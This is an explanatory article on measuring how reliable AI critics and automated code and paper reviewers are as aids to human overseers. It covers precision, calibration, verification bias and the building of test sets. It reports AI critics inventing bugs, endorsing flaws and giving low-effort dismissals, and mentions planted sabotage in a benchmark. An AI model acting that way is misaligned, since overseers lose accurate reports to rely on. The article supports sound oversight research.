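# Calibrating AI critics whose objections guide human overseers

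## What an AI critic does and what it means for it to be calibrated

An AI critic is an AI system that reads a piece of work, such as a program, an essay or a list of references, and flags possible errors in it. The work may come from a person or another AI system. A human overseer then reviews the work with the help of these flags and makes the final judgement. A critic is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the flags it rates at 70% confidence point to real errors. Overseers need to know how far to trust each flag because critics are often wrong and checking flags takes time.

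OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives a small example of the overseer's problem. ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called /safedir. Its function worked out the file's full path and checked whether that path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to critique such code, flagged this check as insecure. Its objection was that a user could bypass the check with a similarly named directory or a symbolic link (an entry that redirects to a file elsewhere).

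Anyone can check whether this flag is right. The path /safedir-old/passwords starts with the right eight characters but lies outside the directory, so the function would let it through, as the flag says. The first repair the critic suggests, comparing the directories that the two paths have in common, would handle similar names but not symbolic links, because the function never looks up where a link leads.

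Other flags are plain mistakes. The organisers of the machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) tried to catch references that AI had invented by running software that looked up submitted papers' references in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software also flagged references to real papers, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The organisers reported a "significant false positive rate", and at least three people looked at each submission with flagged references.

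### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An item either contains an error or is sound, and the critic either flags it or stays silent. There are four possible outcomes: a right flag (flagging a real error), a false flag (flagging sound work), a right silence (staying silent on sound work), and a missed error (staying silent on faulty work). The overseer then judges the item and can make mistakes independently of the critic, either by seeing an error where there is none (an overcall) or by passing work that contains one (a miss).

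Four rates describe the critic's work. The base rate is the share of all items that contain a real error. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the critic catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free items that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. This is the rate an overseer experiences, because the overseer sees the flags one by one and does not know which items are error-free.

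Take 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain an error, and a critic with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate.

| | Answer contains an error | Answer is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic flags it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Critic is silent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is 40 out of 135, about 30%. Seven flags in ten are false, although the critic catches most errors and leaves 90% of sound answers alone. The cause is the 950 sound answers, which offer 19 times as many chances for a false flag as the 50 faulty ones offer for a right flag. With sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is

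precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Precision is easier to calculate from the ratio of right flags to false flags, which is (*s*/*f*) × (*b*/(1 − *b*)). Here that is 8 × 1/19, or 8 right flags for every 19 false ones. The first factor depends on the critic, and the second on the share of answers that contain errors. The same critic's precision would be 67% if 200 of the 1,000 answers contained errors, but about 7% if only 10 did.

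*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how often AI systems that look for invented references are right when they flag one. It took 2% as a realistic share of invented references in conference submissions. At that base rate, one in every six to ten flags from the best systems was correct, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best precision, wrongly flagging only 5% of genuine references, but it caught under half of the invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about 92% of invented references and wrongly flagged 16% of genuine ones.

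A critic's false-alarm rate also depends on the work it reviews. When Kim and colleagues switched from older papers to ones published after GPT-5.1's training data ended, the model's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as invented. An overseer therefore learns very little from a precision figure without knowing the base rate and the kind of work it was measured on.

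### Calibration and discrimination

A critic is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often its objections are correct. It discriminates well if it gives real errors higher scores than sound work, whatever the scores' absolute level. A critic can have one of these properties without the other.

A critic can be perfectly calibrated without helping the overseer find errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Similarly, a critic could assign a 5% chance of error to each of the 1,000 answers in the table. That would be correct on average but wouldn't show the overseer which answers to check.

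Less extreme cases also have this problem. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with middling discrimination that got 25% of questions wrong. To cut errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. A critic with similar scores would have to flag about half of the sound work to reduce errors by the same amount.

*A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model*, a paper on prostate-cancer prognosis, illustrates the opposite failure. Its example model predicts a 7% risk for one patient and 1% for another, when the observed risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly, but its estimates are too low to be useful. If an AI critic made the same mistake, an overseer who read "7% likely to be an error" would reasonably move on to the next item, even though the actual chance of an error was 70%.

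Language models show this second pattern in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five openly available models on trivia questions, then asked each model whether its own answer was correct. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to "Yes" relative to "No". Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one about 78% of the time, but its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 41 percentage points on average.

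Stronger models can do much better. On Kim and colleagues' reference-checking task, the calibration gap was about four points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was about 30 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though that model had the fewest false alarms of the language models, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a model is well calibrated either.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If a critic ranks cases well, someone with enough checked cases can correct its scores, for example by reading 7% as 70%. No such correction can make a constant score informative. Studies also assess calibration far less often than discrimination, according to systematic reviews cited in *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk prediction.

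### What the confidence is about

Suppose a critic flags an error in an answer and reports "30%". The number could be the probability that the flag is right, or the probability that the answer contains any error. When the critic flags nothing, an overseer wants a different probability, which is the chance that the critic has missed nothing.

The table above counts every flag on a faulty answer as right, but a real critic may object to a correct line while the actual mistake is three lines below. If that happened in 6 of the 40 cases, only 34 of the 135 flags would be right, or 25%, although 30% of the flagged answers would still contain an error. If one answer has three flags, each with a 30% chance of being right, and the flags are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one is right. Flags on the same answer are rarely independent, since a single misreading of the task can produce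 all three, so the true figure is probably between 30% and 66%.

Overseers also need a separate estimate of how often unflagged answers are sound. In the example, 855 of the 865 unflagged answers are sound, or 98.8%, but 95% of all the answers were sound before the critic read them, and the critic misses one in five faulty answers. If 200 answers were faulty instead of 50, about 5% of the unflagged answers would contain an error, and the overseer could not detect the difference from the lack of a flag.

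A critic can also be right about one fault and fail to mention another. The printed part of ChatGPT's file function raises FileAccessError, an error type that is not built into Python and that the printed lines never define. CriticGPT's printed comment does not mention it. An overseer who confirmed the flag about directories and fixed that line would have learned nothing about the problem with FileAccessError.

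When an AI critic raises no objection, how much that should reassure an overseer depends on which model it is and what it could see. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in its coding tool that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in the middle of a session. The change that caused the bug passed multiple human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and the bug affected users from March 26 to April 10, 2026. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the change again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given the related code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

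Existing products often give the overseer none of these numbers. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes an automated reviewer whose findings come with a severity label and an explanation, but no stated probability. When the reviewer finds nothing, it posts a notice saying so. The label "Important" means that the bug, if real, should be fixed before the change is merged, but a hurried reader could easily mistake this severity rating for certainty that the bug exists.

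### Breast screening and computer-aided detection

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer have worked with machine-made flags for decades. A screening programme invites women to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A radiologist examines the images and decides whether anything looks suspicious enough for a call-back, a request that the woman return for more tests. A diagnosis usually comes only after further images or a biopsy, the removal of a little tissue for examination.

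NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers found among 2.15 million women screened in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000. The true base rate is a little higher because screening misses some cancers. At a base rate of 9 per 1,000, the critic in the worked example would produce about 7 correct flags and 99 false ones for every 1,000 women.

Radiologists miss cancers either because they never look properly at the spot or because they see it and dismiss it. Doctors later diagnose some of these as interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* cites studies in which 16% to 27% of interval cancers had left some visible sign on the earlier images.

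Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on an image, mainly to draw attention to those that nobody looked at. In the United States, its use with digital screening mammograms grew from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. Under the American rules described in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009), radiologists must interpret a digital mammogram before they see the software's marks. They then review the marks, but they may not drop a suspicion of their own because the software left that spot unmarked. In one study the paper cites, radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the marks.

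A mark thus often does not lead to a call-back. In the test described in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked about 82% of the cancer-free cases, while radiologists who saw the marks would have called back 24% of those cases.

"Recall" means different things in machine learning and radiology. In machine learning, it is the share of real errors that a system catches, so higher is better. In radiology, the recall rate is the share of screened women whom radiologists ask to return, so a higher rate means more worry and more tests. Calling the first "sensitivity" and the second "call-back rate" removes the ambiguity.

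### How far the comparison goes

The arithmetic carries over unchanged, and so does the division of labour, in which software marks possible problems and a person decides. The temptation to relax when the software marks nothing carries over too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who built OpenAI's automated code reviewer, warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Not every tool produces so many false marks, however. OpenAI deliberately gave up some sensitivity to keep them down, and programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

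A CAD mark only shows a place on an image, whereas a critic gives reasons. Reasons help an overseer who can check them, as with the file path above. But they can also lead an overseer into a mistake, and OpenAI acknowledges that its human trainers sometimes mislabelled work after seeing flaws that the critic had made up. This is over-reliance, which means following the machine when it is wrong and the person alone would have been right. Even accurate critiques steer attention, and *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports from its feasibility study that a detailed AI critique can influence which issues human supervisors attend to.

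The critic may also be related to the system whose work it checks, which has no counterpart in mammography. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer use the same underlying model. If the model gets something wrong when writing code, it may well get the same thing wrong when reviewing it. Evidence on how much this matters is limited. Trębacz and colleagues judge their reviewer similarly effective on human-written and model-written code, but when they reduced the computation it could use, its sensitivity to known bugs fell faster on the model's code.

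The most serious difference is in how clearly the truth can be established. A biopsy can show whether a marked spot was cancer, and interval cancers reveal some of the misses. Some flags on code can be tested just as clearly, but many flags can't. Trębacz and colleagues could measure how many known bugs their reviewer rediscovered, but could not tell whether its new findings were correct without asking more people. For references, Kim and colleagues found no agreed definition of a "hallucinated" citation, and which checker performs best depends on whether the definition includes real papers cited with the wrong details.

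People also disagree about whether an AI critic's objection is right. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 470 discussions under AI review comments that programmers had left unresolved. In 63 of them, the programmer showed or asserted that the comment was factually wrong. In another 27, the programmer disagreed or saw no need for the change. One replied "I don't think there's a bug here", which leaves an outsider unable to tell who was right.

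Counting complaints is not a reliable way to measure how often a critic raises false flags. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. But the true share of false flags could be a good deal higher. Busy programmers may ignore a bad flag without marking it, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic rolls out Code Review for Claude Code* points out, and Anthropic had published no comparison with expert reviewers' judgements.

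## Collecting test cases and judging which objections are right

Checking whether a critic is right 70% of the time when it says "70%" requires collecting many flags with that number and judging which are right. About 80 such flags would be enough to estimate the true share to within 10 percentage points. Judges' mistakes distort the result. Suppose 70% of the flags are right, but the judges reject one in five of the right flags because they can't follow them, and accept one in ten of the false ones. They would count 59% as right, and a well-calibrated critic would look overconfident by 11 points.

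Someone also has to check the work that the critic did not object to, to find any flaws it missed. Researchers have used five main methods to determine what is actually wrong with a piece of work.

| Method | What settles the question | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Whoever inserted the error knows where it is | Planted errors differ from natural ones |
| Errors people found earlier | Records of past reviews and repairs | Errors that people overlooked count as sound work |
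| Executable tests | The program passes or fails | Tests can be incomplete, or demand something the task never stated |
| Expert panels | Several people give a verdict | Experts disagree, and a persuasive flag can sway them |
| Later outcomes | Events such as a cancer diagnosis | Answers come late, and some errors never surface |

### From misleading summaries to CriticGPT

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Labellers read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and wrote down every flaw they could find. Those who also saw up to eight critiques from a model found about 50% more flaws. But some of the extra flaws might have been false ones that labellers accepted from the model, so the count alone can't distinguish a useful critic from a persuasive but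 mistaken one.

To tell valid objections from invalid ones, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had built in. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The writers also judged the labellers' other objections, and considered 71% valid when labellers had help and 73% when they did not, so the extra objections raised with help were not mostly false. However, the writers were judging criticism of their own summaries, and nobody checked their verdicts against a second opinion.

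Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the same idea to code and introduced CriticGPT. The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and, for each bug, to write the comment a reviewer would have made on catching it. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team did not enforce this strictly.

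Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each critique on separate scales from 1 to 7 for whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks (complaints too minor to help), whether it contained an invented bug, how concise it was and how good it was overall. Separate ratings matter because the same critique can catch a serious bug and also contain an invented one.

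The team used the overall ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a critique. They then used reinforcement learning to make CriticGPT write critiques that the reward model scored highly. This made the critic cautious, with fewer false claims but also fewer real bugs caught. To get longer critiques, the team added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It forces the critic to quote another piece of the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats this for four rounds. From the 28 critiques this produces, it chooses the one with the highest value of

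reward-model score + *w* × number of quoted passages.

A larger *w* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also make more false claims. The team could therefore adjust this trade-off by changing *w*, without retraining the critic. They did not know which balance would best serve the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting, which was too expensive.

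Human raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in more than 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs and 63% on natural bugs, which earlier raters had noticed in ChatGPT's code. The human reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. When people started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete or edit its comments, raters preferred the result to an unassisted person's critique in 60% of comparisons. These teams of a person and CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working alone.

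Raters can prefer a critique that contains a false claim if it also catches a serious bug, so a preference rate does not measure how many objections are right. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that CriticGPT still invented bugs quite often.

In another experiment, the team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

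This gap has several possible causes. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT picked out, and these may have been worse than average. The critiques may also have helped people notice real problems, or led them to see problems that were not there. The experiment cannot separate these effects, because nobody knew beforehand which answers contained errors.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

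Researchers plant errors partly because natural ones are scarce. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 points takes about 60 errors. If 5% of answers contain an error, finding that many means checking about 1,200 answers in full. Planted errors also make judging easier. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught a specified bug than on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. Without a specified bug, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better.

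But critics can do well on planted errors and badly on natural ones. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a model to spot places where a program uses the wrong variable, using examples with such bugs inserted at random. The model was nearly perfect on new programs with bugs inserted in the same way, but its sensitivity dropped by 56% on real bugs from GitHub. A general-purpose language model that never trained on such artificial bugs may lose less, but CriticGPT showed a milder form of the problem when it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs its contractors inserted.

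The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study were not a fair sample either. Somebody had already caught each one, and they were easier for people to find than the inserted bugs. Neither set represents the natural errors that people overlook, which is where an overseer most needs help.

Planted errors vary in realism and difficulty. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates bugs planted in machine-learning code from 1 to 5 for realism. The lowest-rated are open sabotage with made-up comments to justify it, and the highest-rated look like honest mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy, so he began deleting necessary information as well as inserting mistakes. The best system caught 71 of the final 100. Seven errors, all deletions, escaped every system. One of these removed a paper's statement that the researchers had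 reported all their measures.

A test made only of inserted mistakes would have hidden this weakness. However, Litvak does not know how common such omissions are in real papers. If they are common, the best system's sensitivity in practice could be well below 71%.

Planted errors also need checking. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) examined 40 of the errors that its software had planted in papers and judged 33 to be real errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. If all 40 were counted as real, a perfect critic would be marked as missing at least 2.

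Researchers can also give the critic untouched copies to measure false flags. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* with 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper, usually with four errors per copy, ranging from subtle to blatant. They kept the number of errors low because a paper full of mistakes would be unrealistic.

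Untouched papers can also contain real errors, so Zubeldia and colleagues used AI models and automatic calculations to judge the flags on them. For most systems, fewer than 10% of these flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The researchers call this share a "false-positive rate", but it reflects precision, not how often the systems flag correct work. It also leaves out ambiguous flags, some of which may be false.

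*EngTrace* (2025) uses a stricter comparison. It shows an AI judge two versions of the same step in an engineering solution, separately, one with a planted defect and one without. The judge gets credit only if it flags the faulty version and not the other, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. Four AI judges labelled at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors.

### What records of human review leave out

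Records of past reviews supply natural errors, but only those that someone noticed and thought worth mentioning. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) scores AI reviewers on 50 proposed code changes with 136 known issues. Reviewers from at least three independent families of tools agreed on 41 issues that were not on the list, all of which the scoring counts as false flags. Many of these are probably real issues, although agreement does not prove it, since different models can make the same mistake.

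For this reason, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports how many known findings its reviewers recovered but gives no precision figure. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) instead sorts flags into three groups: confirmed by a human reviewer's comment, plausible but unmatched, and fabricated. If 100 flags split into 40 confirmed, 45 plausible and 15 fabricated, precision is 40% if only confirmed flags count as correct and 85% if plausible ones count too. The test then couldn't show whether a critic that states 60% confidence is overconfident or underconfident.

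The problem is worse where people's objections are matters of judgement. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a software project, typically by listing commands to run and conventions to follow. No compiler or test can show whether these instructions are true, up to date or necessary. The study collected 2,870 proposed changes that touched these files, and about 72% of them received no substantive review of the instructions.

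The researchers assembled a reference list of concerns from the remaining discussions. Two people reviewed each concern, considering whether the author later changed the text, how others replied and whether the claim was true. They removed 25 of 1,987 comments as wrong. The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the full project as it stood at the time of each change, and counted how many of 1,912 human concerns the AI reviewers raised.

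| AI reviewer | Model | Human concerns raised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 3.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 1.3% |

Together, the three AI reviewers raised 6.9% of the human concerns. These figures measure agreement with particular human reviewers, who often objected that a rule was unnecessary or that something was missing. The AI reviewers received no credit for valid concerns outside the list of human ones, and the researchers did not measure precision. Low effort also affected the results, since about a third of Codex's reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters. Even so, an overseer who took silence for approval would often have been misled, because in 78% of the changes none of the three raised any of the human concerns. Where the outcome was recorded, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three had missed.

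Sometimes the AI reviewers endorsed the flaw. In one project, a human reviewer pointed out that the instruction file referred to a directory that did not exist, but OpenCode praised the same file for its "correct folder structure". In another, the author had decided to focus on one version of Python and leave out graphics processors for now, and Codex recommended the opposite on both points. An endorsement can do more harm than silence because it gives the overseer a reason to stop looking. A test that only counts flags treats both as a miss. Yang and colleagues give these cases as examples and do not estimate how often they occur.

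The third example from Yang and colleagues shows that a verdict also needs a date, because the correct answer can change. Codex and Claude Code both told an author that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, when a human reviewer had confirmed that it was Java 21. Yang and colleagues say the AI reviewers made up Java 25. But Java 25 did come out with long-term support in September 2025, so the AI reviewers may have judged an older change by newer facts.

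### Tests, panels and later outcomes

Executable tests can judge a program without relying on human opinion. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model write short programs and ran a visible and a hidden set of tests on them. Programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones counted as faulty. A critic that read each program eight times, without seeing the hidden tests, flagged 30% of the faulty programs and 16% of those that passed both sets.

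Incomplete task descriptions explain some of the apparent misses. Critics from three model families all failed to flag 57 of the faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these, the task description did not specify the behavior that the hidden tests checked. A critic that does not flag such a program may have read the task correctly and still be counted as wrong.

Some apparent false alarms were correct, too. In a separate experiment on scientific results, Dong built 74 reports that were meant to be free of errors, and the critic flagged 12 of them. Eight of those flags identified real defects in how Dong had built the reports. If he had not read the flags, he would have counted those eight as errors by the critic.

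Tests also judge the whole program, while an overseer wants to know whether a particular flag is right. Dong tried to check the flags on 20 programs that had passed the hidden tests by running each program on the inputs that the critic's objections mentioned. Two programs gave different results from the reference solution, which supports the critic. Nine matched it every time, and the flags on the other nine yielded no usable input, leaving those nine cases unsettled.

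McAleese and colleagues checked whether critiques help people reach the right verdict. They showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked them to pick the one that worked. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly improve the contractors' accuracy. That critic lacked the later search procedure, but the result is a reason not to assume that critiques people like will also make their judgements more accurate.

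When no test exists, researchers use expert panels. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, three breast radiologists jointly reviewed cancers that an AI system had scored as low risk. They had all the clinical information, including pathology reports. Using all this information is the best way to establish what was there, but a faint sign probably looks more obvious to someone who knows it was cancer. A panel deciding whether a critic should have caught an error could therefore give a first verdict before seeing the outcome.

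AI researchers often use panels of models as judges because they are cheaper than people. Zubeldia and colleagues used models from three companies to decide whether a review had caught a planted error, and all three agreed in 93.5% of cases. But models can agree and still be wrong, and the researchers compared the panel with a human judge on only one paper.

In mammography, later diagnoses can show whether the radiologist's reading was right for nearly every woman, without extra biopsies. The Danish study *Screening mammography* linked screening records to a national pathology register. It counted a breast cancer as detected by screening if radiologists called the woman back and doctors diagnosed the cancer within six months of the screening. It counted a cancer diagnosed within 24 months of a clear result as an interval cancer. If no diagnosis followed, it counted a call-back as a false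 alarm and a clear result as correct.

These records have gaps and take years to complete. *Interval cancers in the Dutch breast cancer screening programme* reports that researchers could not link the records of women screened in 1993 to the cancer registry until 1996. It estimates that about 4% of interval cancers went unreported, partly because some women were treated in another region. A review of seven studies, *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, found that measured error rates depended partly on how complete the follow-up was.

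An interval cancer is weak evidence that the reader made a mistake, since most leave no visible sign on the earlier images. For AI critics, the equivalents are events such as bug reports and retractions. These are useful for checking old verdicts, but the model may be out of use by the time they arrive.

### Verification bias and the missing misses

Verification bias arises when the critic's output determines which items get a proper check. In medicine, the definitive test is often invasive, so doctors mostly give it to patients whose first test was positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients whose scans looked normal or nearly so, only 57 had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. Checking flagged and unflagged cases by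 different standards like this can also distort the results.

Overseers of AI critics face the same temptation, because expert time is expensive and they can use the flags to decide where to look. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the critic flagged 40 of the 50 faulty answers and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Suppose someone checks all 135 flagged answers and a random 86 of the 865 unflagged ones, and finds one faulty answer among the 86.

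| Answers checked | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 135 flagged | 100% | 100% |
| Flagged plus 86 unflagged, all counted equally | 98% | 53% |
| The same, with each unflagged answer counted about ten times | 80% | 10% |

The third row gives the true rates because each unflagged answer in the sample stands for about ten that nobody checked. But this correction depends heavily on which answers are sampled. There is about a 35% chance that the sample contains none of the ten missed errors, which would put the estimated sensitivity at 100%. If it contained two, the estimate would fall to 67%. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*, reaches the same conclusion about the standard corrections. The only real remedy is to check more unflagged items,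 which also applies to audits of a critic in use.

### Why test sets rich in errors inflate precision

Researchers often fill half of a test set with faulty items to save effort. This leaves sensitivity and the false-alarm rate unchanged if the items are otherwise typical, but it inflates precision. On such a set, the critic in the example would have a precision of 89% instead of 30%.

He and colleagues saw this with their bug detector. After switching from planted to real bugs, they added a lot of sound code to imitate real projects, and precision fell to 3%. The test set they later built for this type of bug contained 336 faulty functions and 61,539 sound ones.

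Calibration suffers in the same way. If someone adjusts the critic's confidence on the balanced set, it will learn to say "89%" for flags that are right 30% of the time in practice. The correction uses odds, the ratio of right flags to false ones:

odds in use = odds in the test × (*b*/(1 − *b*)) / (*t*/(1 − *t*)),

where *b* is the base rate in use and *t* is the share of faulty items in the test. In the example, this turns 8 to 1 on the balanced set back into 8 to 19. The formula assumes that the errors and the sound work in the test resemble those in use, so it cannot repair a test built from unrealistic planted errors.

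### A procedure for building a test set

1. Write down what counts as an error, what the task requires and the date by which to judge facts. Decide whether a flag must identify the actual mistake or only a faulty item.
2. Draw a random sample of the work the critic will review. Have people check all of it if possible. Otherwise, check a random share of the unflagged items too, and record how large that share is so that each one can count for the right number.
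3. Build a separate set with planted errors, including omissions, and keep an untouched copy of each item. Ask someone other than the person who planted an error to confirm that it is one.
4. Run tests wherever they can settle a flag. Give the rest to at least two judges who see neither the critic's stated confidence nor each other's verdicts.
5. Let the judges mark flags as right, wrong or unsettled, and report how much the results change if the unsettled ones all turn out right or all wrong. Record endorsements of a flaw separately from silence.
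6. Read every flag on supposedly sound work, and correct the label if the critic is right. Check a sample of unflagged items just as carefully, so that corrections don't all favour the critic.
7. Report sensitivity and the false-alarm rate together, with natural and planted errors kept apart. Calculate precision for the base rate expected in use.
8. Set aside part of the natural sample before anyone adjusts the critic, and use it only for the final test.

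## Measuring how well a critic ranks errors and how honest its confidence is

A checked test set lets researchers measure a critic's discrimination and its calibration, which need separate measures because one can improve without the other. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for stating a confidence close to how often it was right. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank, but it became no better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It had mostly learned to move between a few confidence values it used often.

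### Building an ROC curve

Suppose a critic reads ten answers, four of which contain an error, and scores each for how likely it is to contain one. We draw the ROC curve by lowering the threshold past the answers one at a time, starting from the highest score. Each faulty answer the threshold passes raises sensitivity by a quarter, and each sound one raises the false-alarm rate by a sixth.

| Threshold | Answer with this score | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision |
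|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Error | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 85% | Error | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | Sound | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 70% | Error | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 60% | Sound | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 50% | Sound | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | Error | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 30% | Sound | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 20% | Sound | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| 10% | Sound | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the critic flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Random scores would give a roughly diagonal line, while perfect scores would take the curve straight up to 100% sensitivity before it moved right.

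The area under the curve summarizes the ranking in one number. Each sound answer adds a strip one-sixth wide and as tall as the sensitivity at that point. The six strips have heights of 50%, 75%, 75%, 100%, 100% and 100%, which gives an area of 0.83. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen faulty answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half. In the example, the critic orders 20 of the 24 such pairs correctly.

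The area doesn't reflect how harmful each kind of mistake is, and it includes thresholds that nobody would use. Of the 0.83 in this example, 0.50 comes from the right half of the plot, where the critic flags at least half of all sound answers. If overseers can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 10%, a critic with a smaller area but a curve that rises more steeply at the start could serve them better.

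The area also does not depend on the base rate. If there were 19 sound answers for every faulty one, and the scores within each group were distributed as before, the ROC curve would not change, but precision at the 70% threshold would fall from 75% to 19%.

### When precision says more

A curve of precision against sensitivity shows that fall, which matters most when errors are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes AI evaluators that look for failures in an educational AI system. Before the developers revised the evaluators, 24 of their 4,002 flags were right, or 0.6%. Afterwards, 43 of 88 were right, or 49%. This is a large change for the people reading the flags, but it could be hard to see on an ROC plot. If the evaluators had read 200,000 sound answers, for example, their false-alarm rate would have gone from 2% to 0.02%, a tiny shift at the plot's left edge.

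*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems spot peer-review comments that misstate the paper under review. Of the comments on language-processing papers, 4.8% misstated the paper. GPT-5.5 reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 when it read the whole paper for each comment. Having GPT-5.5 split each comment into claims without seeing the paper, and a less expensive model check those claims against the paper, worked equally well and cost less.

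The precision can't be calculated from that area alone. If the scores of accurate and inaccurate comments both followed bell curves of the same width, about one in nine of the most suspicious 5% of comments would contain an error. If the scores were distributed differently, the precision could be much higher or lower for the same area.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting the ROC area and treats both curves as optional because they add little to it. It uses a separate analysis of benefits and harms to show whether a model is useful. A report on a critic could also leave out the full precision curve if it gives the precision at the threshold in use.

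### Critics that raise several objections

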